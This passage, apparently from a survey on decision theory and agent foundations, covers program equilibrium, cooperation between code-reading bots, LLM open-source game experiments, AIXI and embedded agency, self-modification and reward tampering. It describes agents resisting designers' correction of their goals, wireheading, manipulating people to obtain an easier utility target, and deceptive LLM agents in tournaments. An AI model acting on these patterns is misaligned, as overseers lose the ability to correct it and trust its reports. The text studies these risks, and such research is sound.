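5. Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates.

This theorem also led an agent to take the $5 bill and leave the $10, through a self-fulfilling proof. Here the self-fulfilling proof leads to a better result because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation. By the same argument, a program that looked for a proof of defection, and defected when it found one, would defect against its own copy.

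The proof uses only what the programs do, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, including systems that contradict each other, as long as both can prove everything that some suitable common system proves.

A closely related program, which is easier to understand, looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will cooperate. Against a copy, "it cooperates" and "its opponent cooperates" are the same claim, so the proof is immediate.

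### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets $3 when it could have got $4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The second condition excludes opponents that cooperate with everyone.

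These are the row program's winnings against each opponent:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $3 | $0 | $0 | $3 | $0 |
| DefectBot | $4 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| CliqueBot | $4 | $1 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| FairBot | $3 | $1 | $1 | $3 | $3 |
| PrudentBot | $4 | $1 | $1 | $3 | $3 |

PrudentBot checks its second condition in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it can't rule out that it also proves the opposite, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA alone for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

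The test against a third program is also necessary. Barasz and colleagues consider "modal agents", which act only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler programs. They prove that a modal agent that checks only how the opponent behaves towards it can't provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot, because once FairBot's cooperation is provable, such an agent can't distinguish the two.

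Barasz and colleagues question whether repaying blind trust is a virtue, using the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost never does. This makes the virus a CooperateBot in the game's terms, yet people don't feel obliged to infect their friends in return. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it, negotiating with it might make sense. The example works because people don't care about viruses. Someone who cared about the other party's welfare would have different payoffs, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

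No program, including PrudentBot, is optimal against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. This problem remains even if only modal agents compete, because for any two that ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal way to exclude such opponents.

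### Searching for a limited time

As defined so far, FairBot may search through infinitely many proofs. A real program has to stop, for example after checking every proof of up to k symbols. Two FairBots with this limit seem unable to cooperate, since each would need a proof of at most k symbols about the result of the other's search, which itself covers every proof of up to k symbols.

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots cooperate if their limits on proof length are large enough, even if the limits differ. This follows from a theorem about a statement that depends on a number k. Suppose a formal system proves that, for all large k, the statement is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then, for all large enough k, the statement has such a proof. Later papers call the bounded FairBot DupocBot, for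 "defect unless proof of cooperation".

The program always finishes, but checking every proof would take far too long in practice. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and useful proofs are much longer. If the opponent is a large neural network, there may be no manageable proof of what it will do.

### Simulating the opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a program that can simulate its opponent without looping forever. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

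Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 5%. The first has a 95% chance of simulating the second, which in that simulation has a 95% chance of simulating the first, and so on. The average number of nested simulations is

(1 − ε)/ε = 0.95/0.05 = 19

and the chance of needing 100 or more is about 0.6%. The chain ends, with probability 1, when some simulated program cooperates outright. Every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

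An opponent gains $1 by defecting, but its chance of receiving $3 drops by 95 percentage points, which loses it $2.85 on average, so neither player gains by switching. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time and averages 95 cents instead of $1. It also cooperates with CooperateBot. Its advantage is that it only has to run the opponent, so it can deal with code that nobody can analyse.

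The simulating program also cooperates with FairBot, which searches for proofs, as Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Programmers can therefore choose different methods without consulting each other, and their programs will still cooperate.

With three players, the method fails if each program simulates both of the others. When ε is 5%, each program starts 1.9 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially. By the formula of Cooper and colleagues, the chance that the process ever stops is only ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

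Cooper and colleagues repair this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates everyone at earlier positions by passing on the sequence with some of its first numbers removed. Simulations always move towards the start of the game, so they end. If the programs store results instead of recalculating them, the average running time is also finite. In this setting, Cooper and colleagues recover nearly all of Tennenholtz's theorem, for any number of players.

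Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can't reach some outcomes. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can usually take 14, and the others can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects 75% of the time. The other two programs detect this only through their own random simulations, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. However they punish, the first pirate averages at least 10.65 pieces, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can keep all three pirates cooperating, as long as the programs can't punish by refusing to halt.

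A program can sometimes do better by simulating the other player more than once. In another of their games, the first player has $3 and may keep it or send it to the second, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player then either returns $4, which counts as fair, or keeps everything. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second once and sends the money only if the result is fair. A second player who is greedy a quarter of the time then averages $2.25, compared with $2 for always being fair. If the program requires fair results in two separate simulations, that player averages only about $1.69.

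### What people have built

People have run tournaments for programs that read each other's code, with discouraging results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. The organisers of a 2014 successor built safe simulation of opponents into the programming language. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament where many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway. Filan entered a later contest for short JavaScript programs that allowed up to three entries per person. He realised afterwards that he should have written two programs whose only purpose was to cooperate with his third.

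Glass wrote nine strategies in ordinary English instead of code. He had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each pair and decide whether the first strategy would share a sum of money with the second or take it all. Receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost. The winning strategy shared with exactly those that would share with it. The strategies that always shared or always took came eighth and ninth. When the winner met itself, both sharing and taking were consistent with its rule, and the model chose sharing. No theorem guarantees that another judge would do the same, and the ranking depends on which strategies took part.

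The proof-searching programs have advanced further in theory than in tournaments. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with software that uses provability logic, instead of searching for proofs, to calculate how modal agents act towards each other. Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) formalises these agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but without limits on proof length.

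Duclaux and colleagues later added the limits, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Language models wrote most of their 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months, and Lean checked every theorem. One result settles a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell posed in 2022. It concerns DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. When they meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever their common limit on proof length. The argument is short:

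1. The formal system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable labels. Swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. The swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. So in a match between them, they must do opposite things.
3. DupocBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. So it can't be the one that cooperates while the other defects.

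CupodBot is therefore exploitable, although its rule sounds like a generous version of DupocBot's. Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example from the 2022 paper. A program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect" will defect against everyone, even CooperateBot. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, because a proof would make the program defect, which would make the "if" part false and the whole sentence true.

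Nobody yet knows whether a PrudentBot that can only search proofs of up to k symbols cooperates with itself. It would have to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of that length fails. Two of these PrudentBots cooperate if such a proof fits and defect if it doesn't, in which case the design loses the property that motivated it.

### Language models as authors

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, presented in December 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models do this. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. To find out whether the models relied on helpful names, they repeated the test without comments or class names, and again with every name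 scrambled.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

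The best of these models misjudged about one program in eight, though all of them are now well behind the leading models. An agent that relied on such judgements when deciding to cooperate could be exploited in a way that FairBot cannot.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs against each other. At each of ten stages in a run, both agents saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program, which played ten rounds. Each agent had one of three aims: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times each on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game in which players collect coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour.

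Every type generally did best against the agents that avoided deception. The deceptive agents exploited the honest ones a little, but didn't substantially outperform their opponents overall. In simulated populations where types with above-average payoffs became more common, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but plain payoff maximisers took over in the coin game.

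The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and less and less after that, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they soon became simple variants of tit for tat. That strategy works because the game lasts ten rounds. It would be useless in a single round, where program equilibrium matters most. The tests therefore show that models can write sensible programs for such games, but they give little evidence about whether models would find something like FairBot when they needed it. The simulated populations also left out some programs that an agent could switch to, so "stable" is a weaker condition here than in Tennenholtz's definition.

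Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to read the opponent's current program, write a program in reply, and revise that reply using its score and the results of software tests. They report that this method solves several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. The players in such games largely want the same thing, so these games test coordination more than resistance to exploitation.

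### Too many equilibria

Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible without making it the only stable result. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, since neither owner gains by switching alone. Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria among eight programs, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. (For two pairings that depend on the open question about proof length, they assumed that the proofs don't fit.) In one group of equilibria the players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. In an intermediate equilibrium, both players pick at random from three programs, cooperate with each other 61% of the time and average a payoff of 1.5.

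Cooperation can also be unequal. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of one program that always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages $1.80 and the second $3.40. The first player accepts this because the second player's program always defects against any other program, which would leave the first with at most $1. By the same reasoning, the second player could cooperate as little as a third of the time.

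Now suppose each player submits a program that accepts only the better side of this deal. Neither program is the one the other requires, so both defect and get $1. The updateless agents that make incompatible demands fail in the same way. Generalising FairBot or PrudentBot doesn't solve this. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural generalisations turn other games into bargaining problems but don't specify how to bargain. They expect more trouble when three programs have to divide a prize and get nothing unless a majority agrees on the split.

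An equal split is an obvious compromise when the players' positions are symmetrical. A program could insist on it without always rejecting a greedier opponent. If the opponent demands $3.40 instead of $3, the program can accept with a probability below 83% and otherwise defect, leaving both with $1. The opponent then averages less than the $3 it would have got from an equal split. But this requires a standard of fairness, and if two programs have different standards, each will treat the other as greedy and they will lose some of the gains from cooperating. When the players have different options or care about different things, there may be no obvious equal split.

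### When to refuse a threat

Threats raise the same problem in a harsher form. Suppose one program can demand $40 from another and, if it doesn't get the money, do damage that costs the victim $100 and itself $10. In one program equilibrium, the blackmailer's program does the damage unless it meets a program that pays, and the victim's program pays because $40 is less than $100. In another, the victim's program never pays, and the blackmailer's program never does the damage, since it would lose $10 for nothing. Tennenholtz's theorem allows both because it guarantees players only what they could get if everyone else set out to punish them. Oesterheld remarks to Filan that this might be quite bad.

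One reason to refuse blackmail is that a program's code affects which threats it receives. Suppose some blackmailers read the code first and threaten only programs that would pay, while the rest threaten every program and carry out the threat against any that refuse. A program that pays loses $40 to every blackmailer, while one that refuses loses $100 to each of the second kind and nothing to the first. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than 40% of blackmailers are of the second kind. Oesterheld mentions "We don't negotiate with terrorists" as a human equivalent, since other parties can learn a country's rule in advance, much as they could read a program's code.

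This argument doesn't show that refusing is best once a threat has arrived. Schwarz pointed out that among people who actually receive a blackmail demand, those who pay do better. A CDT agent that has already received a demand pays if it believes the threat. An updateless agent refuses if its starting beliefs put the share of indiscriminate blackmailers below 40%, and it keeps refusing even if all blackmailers turn out to be indiscriminate.

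Blackmailers can also use the argument. If victims' programs respond to the code they read, a blackmailer gains by publishing a program that does the damage unless the victim pays, whatever the victim's code contains. Whoever visibly commits first has the advantage. If the victim's refusal is already public, the blackmailer's best option is to leave the victim alone. If the blackmailer's program is public first, the victim's best option is to pay. If both commit without seeing the other's code, the victim loses $100 and the blackmailer loses $10.

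A program that refuses threats also has to recognise them. FairBot in effect tells its opponent to cooperate or face defection, so a rule against giving in to any conditional penalty would forbid the deals that make cooperation stable. One possible test is whether the other party would still do the harmful thing if it had no hope of influencing anyone. FairBot's owner would defect anyway against an opponent that couldn't respond, because defecting pays $1 more, but the blackmailer would never spend $10 on damage for its own sake. The test is clear in these two cases, but less so for the player who cooperates 60% of the time and defects against anyone who asks for more. That player would also defect if it had no hope of influence, so by this test its demand is not a threat, even though it leaves the other player $1.20 worse off than full cooperation would. A program could therefore accept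 that deal even if it passed every test for resisting blackmail.

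## What changes when the agent is part of the world it models?

The programs in the last section could read an opponent's code, but nothing in the game could damage or alter them. A robot's program, however, runs on hardware in the same world it is trying to predict, and other things in that world can overheat, crush or alter that hardware. The robot is an embedded agent, meaning that it is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Most of the mathematics of rational agents leaves this out.

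### AIXI and the video game

The clearest example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a theoretical standard for general intelligence. In each round AIXI sends an act to its environment and gets back an observation and a reward. It chooses the act like this:

1. It considers every program that could be playing the part of the environment, and discards those that disagree with what it has seen so far.
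2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.
3. For each act, it calculates the total reward it can expect up to some final round. It averages over the programs by weight and assumes that it will also choose the best act in every later round.
4. It takes the act with the highest total.

Suppose one round is left and two programs fit the evidence. Under a 10-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Under a 12-bit program, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left.

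Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only from the screen. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and her choice is another fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and she is made of parts that the world can change.

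AIXI can learn how computers behave by observing them, but its hypotheses don't include the possibility that one of them computes AIXI's own choices. Critics have therefore suggested that a robot running AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. One reply is that many people have believed in an immaterial soul and still avoided dangers to their bodies.

AIXI comes closest to representing its own death when it considers programs that stop sending observations. Because some programs stop, the probabilities AIXI gives to the next observation add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, and proves that dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. The choice of zero, which was arbitrary for von Neumann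 and Morgenstern, therefore determines whether the agent tries to survive. If a typical round of life gives a reward of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, death is a loss. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same round gives −0.2 and death becomes the best outcome available. The paper proves that an agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between −1 and 0 will seek death.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a case in which an agent's hardware malfunctions but the agent keeps acting. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear site, and radiation in one room can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose that cleaning the room is worth 10, but half the time the robot smashes equipment instead and loses 30. Entering is then worth −10 on average. AIXI would value entering at 10, however often it had failed before, because it assumes that it will act as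 it plans to, instead of predicting its own later actions. So it would keep going back into the room, planning to clean it each time.

Wyeth thinks some other supposed failures are less serious. Nate Soares described a box of prizes that destroys its contents if it detects heat from an agent thinking too hard, and argued that AIXI could never foresee this. Wyeth replies that a program approximating AIXI could learn from experience what tends to follow its computations, if it controls which ones it runs. But Benson-Tilsen points out that if an act crashes the training program, the run ends before any penalty is recorded, so the worst outcomes are missing from the agent's data.

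### Predicting one's own acts

An obvious repair is to let AIXI predict everything, including its own acts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version called joint AIXI, which treats acts and observations as a single sequence and looks for programs that generate all of it. A program then gains weight by predicting the agent's acts as well as its observations. Acts therefore become evidence about the environment, which makes joint AIXI a kind of EDT agent.

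Joint AIXI chooses its acts by a calculation that no program can carry out, so none of its hypotheses describes how it behaves. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the acts as if an adversary had picked them. They take about the simplest environment possible, in which each act is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the act. They prove that for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the reward will match the act, and the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem. If it starts by giving the program "reward equals act" a weight of one in 1,000, the probability it gives to the true series never drops below one in 1,000, which limits how many bad predictions it can make.

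Wyeth and Hutter prove that if joint AIXI scales up its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns to predict any environment that doesn't involve chance, whatever acts the adversary picks. They doubt that this extends to environments with chance, but the question is open. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce one of the bad sequences, so the theorem about those sequences shows only that learning can fail.

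### The grain of truth

Other Bayesian agents face this difficulty too. A Bayesian agent's predictions are certain to converge on the truth if its prior gives the truth any positive probability. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth" in 1993. It is hard to meet when the world contains other agents who are also making predictions.

Suppose two players repeatedly show each other a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Each player has a list of strategies the other might use. The first player's list contains only "always heads" and "always tails", so that player's best response is to copy whatever the second player showed last time. Copying isn't on the second player's list. If the second player adds it and comes to expect it, the second player's best response is to alternate between heads and tails, which isn't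 on the first player's list. Adding that changes the first player's best response again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding missing strategies one at a time never ends this process. Each list has to contain, from the start, the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on it.

Small lists of this kind exist. In Kalai and Lehrer's example, two people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, then defects forever. A player who expects an opponent from this list does best with a strategy that is also on the list. But the example covers one known game and rules out opponents who use any other strategy.

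In large classes of programs, generally no program can predict every program in the class. If one could, someone could write a contrarian program that uses it to predict its own next move and then does the opposite. The contrarian is hardly more complicated than the predictor, so any reasonable class that contains the predictor also contains the contrarian, and the predictor gets the contrarian's move wrong.

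### Oracles that toss a coin

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used reflective oracles to get round the contrarian program. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?" The machine may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

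Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then a would be 1 and 1 − a would be 0, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then a would be 0 and 1 − a would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
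- If a is 1/2, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

So the oracle tosses a fair coin, and its answers are consistent. (Some machines never output anything. The oracle treats their missing probability as if it were divided among the possible outputs.)

If AIXI's hypotheses are machines with access to a reflective oracle, they can include worlds that contain other agents like AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues corrected and extended the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable prior over the class. They prove that Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly come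 arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by switching strategy alone. In the coin game, the players end up playing unpredictably without being told to randomise. If the players don't know the game, the proof requires them to use Thompson sampling, one of the exploration methods that will eventually try everything, including traps.

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, but one exists that is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, though it can't tell how close it has come. For example, to find out whether another program ever stops, you can run it and guess "no" until it stops, then change your guess to "yes". Your guess is eventually right, but while it is "no" you can't be sure it is final. An agent with a limit-computable oracle can therefore run on an ordinary computer only by acting on its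 current guesses. These improve with more computing time, but no particular decision is guaranteed to be right. AIXI with an unlimited future isn't limit-computable, though a version that settles for nearly optimal acts is.

Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness but grant that it has a serious limitation. In theory the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what the approach implies for a program that improves itself. All the agents must also share one oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and when a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle can determine which equilibrium the players reach. Agents that share an oracle have therefore, in effect, coordinated before they meet.

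### An agent that doubts its own plans

An agent that predicts its own acts has to decide how far to rely on those predictions. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) describe Self-AIXI, which predicts how it will behave later and picks the act that looks best given that prediction, instead of searching through every future plan. They prove that it eventually matches AIXI, assuming, among other things, that its own way of choosing is among the ones it considers. They give no example of a class of ways of choosing that meets this condition, but reflective oracles provide one. Wyeth objects that another of the proof's assumptions nearly amounts to the conclusion.

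Wyeth combines this one-step method with a reflective oracle and joint prediction of acts and observations. The resulting agent can learn to stay out of the radioactive room. After enough bad visits, it predicts that it will smash equipment if it enters, so it values entering at −10.

The same caution can stop the agent from doing something easy. In an example called "sink or swim", the agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. Once in the water, it could swim across or let itself sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −100. An agent that plans ahead decides to jump and then swim. Wyeth's agent jumps only if it is more than about 99% sure that it will choose to swim, and it can't find out without jumping. This is sophisticated choice again, and Wyeth thinks some such trade-off is unavoidable, because an agent that simply trusts its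 plans can't account for damage to its own hardware. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself does nearly as well as a planner, but has since marked it as broken.

### Cooperation without logical counterfactuals

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by researchers mostly at Google, develops joint prediction into a theory of how such agents interact. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole "universe", a program that generates both the agent's acts and everything else. The agent evaluates acts as EDT does.

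The preference for short programs then makes an agent assign a higher probability to other agents running the same program as itself. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. A universe that contains this agent and an unrelated one of the same size takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two copies takes about 1,000, plus perhaps 20 to specify the copying. So if the agent is running this program, the prior probability that the other agent is running it too is roughly 2⁻²⁰, compared with roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if the two programs were independent. The paper proves that a simplicity prior always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its environment in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

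In the game where each player takes $1 or gives the other $3, let q be the agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice. Giving is worth $3 × q, and taking is worth $1 × q + $4 × (1 − q). The agent gives if q is above 2/3, so it doesn't need to read the other player's code or know that it has met an exact copy.

The paper claims that this captures "some of the core intuitions" of FDT without logical counterfactuals. FDT depends on them, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that nobody can yet say how an agent could learn them, even in principle. An agent in the new framework doesn't know which program it is. When it considers giving, it shifts its belief towards universes in which it gives, all of which are logically possible. In many of them, a similar agent gives too.

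The claim is fair for copies and near-copies, but the framework is still a form of EDT. The agent may therefore refuse to smoke in the lesion case, and it would keep its $100 in Nesov's coin game. The problem of untaken acts also remains in a milder form. The prior gives every finite history positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero, but it may still associate an act it almost never takes with strange circumstances, like the cosmic rays that made the better path look bad. The paper proves that a new version of the dogmatic prior exists for any deterministic policy. Under these beliefs, the agent will follow the policy because deviating would be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

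The agents are also incomputable, and they share an oracle or an equivalent device, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult it. The paper leaves open how such an agent could safely modify itself.

### Rewriting the goal

An embedded agent that would keep its decision rule might still change its goals. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will protect their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether an agent does so depends on how it values the future.

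In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it now wins 60% of its games, and would win 1% if it no longer cared about the result. Three kinds of agent would value the command as follows:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Value of leaving its utility alone | Value of typing the command |
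|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will really have then | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason not to type the command. The hedonistic agent types it and then loses interest in chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the command would affect its play, so it is indifferent and may type it by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed as though they stood outside their world, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this way.

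"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. It performs well nearly by definition, since the paper measures performance by the original utility function. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

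Keeping the original goal has disadvantages too. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to stop learning. And if they made the agent explore more than its beliefs justify, to protect it from a bad prior, it may remove the extra exploration.

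### Tampering with the score

The realistic chess agent could also cheat by leaving its utility function alone and altering the chess program to report a win after every move. If its utility is just the latest reward, its current utility function values this at 1, and the theorem gives it no reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for this kind of interference with the evidence or reward that reaches the agent.

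One remedy is to let utility depend on the agent's acts as well as the reward signal, as their framework allows. A designer could then refuse to count a win that follows an edit to the chess program, but would have to recognise every act that amounts to such an edit. Benson-Tilsen also finds wireheading philosophically awkward, because if tampering satisfies the reward function as written, it is hard to explain in what sense the agent departed from what the function specifies.

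Benson-Tilsen also describes a "logical" variant in which the agent tampers with nothing physical. Some proposals define an AI system's utility as the result of a very long calculation, such as a prediction of what people would decide to value after centuries of reflection. The people in that calculation might have AI advisers that reason just as the agent does. If the agent adopts a policy of steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy, the advisers do the same, and the calculation returns an easy goal. The agent's utility function is still "whatever this calculation returns". A CDT agent would treat the result as fixed when it considered its options, so it would see nothing to gain from the policy. An agent that chooses as if it controlled every copy of its reasoning could see a great deal to gain, so the property that helps it cooperate with its copies also gives it a reason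 to manipulate the result. Benson-Tilsen knew of almost no work on the problem.

A universal prior may also contain hypotheses that are themselves agents. AIXI considers programs for every computable world, and some of those worlds would have intelligent inhabitants. If they guessed that someone was using their world to make predictions, they could make it predict accurately until an important decision, then give whatever predictions would push the decision their way. Until then, no evidence would distinguish their program from an unmanipulated one that made the same predictions. Their influence would depend on how short their program was, which nobody knows how to estimate reliably. Demski and Garrabrant see the same danger in any search through a space rich enough to contain agents, since those agents would have a reason to look helpful. Benson-Tilsen suggests running only computations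 that an explicit decision process has approved, or proving that no part of the agent's reasoning can influence its choices for the worse. The first suggestion would rule out AIXI, which by definition considers every program.

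## Do trained systems show these properties?

Most of the agents described so far choose by a rule that somebody wrote by hand or defined on paper. Many AI systems instead learn how to choose through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries acts, receives rewards and shifts towards the acts that bring the most reward. A common kind of learner estimates the value of each act and usually takes the act with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to such a learner when the world responds to its policy as well as to its acts.

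For example, suppose that in a trial, a driverless car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving does better because it causes fewer accidents. But once a whole fleet drives carefully and everybody knows it, other drivers start cutting the cars off, and careful driving works less well than it did in the trial.

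In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability p that the learner will take only the opaque box, but not its choice in a particular round, and fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking only the opaque box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Because the learner's records show this advantage of 5 whatever p is, it takes both boxes increasingly often, until the opaque box is always empty. It ends up with 5 per round, when it could have had 10 by always taking only the opaque box. If the predictor instead foresaw each choice, the opaque box alone would have the higher average in the learner's records, and the same learner would take only that box.

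### Policies that a learner can settle on

A policy, which may give each act a probability, is ratifiable if the acts it selects still look best once the agent expects to follow it. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Once the policy stops changing, the learner's estimates approach what each act earns under it. If the learner were still choosing a worse act, it would come to rank that act lower and move away from the policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every act but takes the best-looking one more and more reliably. In the Newcomb game above, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes, which is also the worst policy.

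A learner may also never settle. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, tries to be in the same city. Here is a version with uneven payoffs:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| You flee to Aleppo | 10 | 5 |

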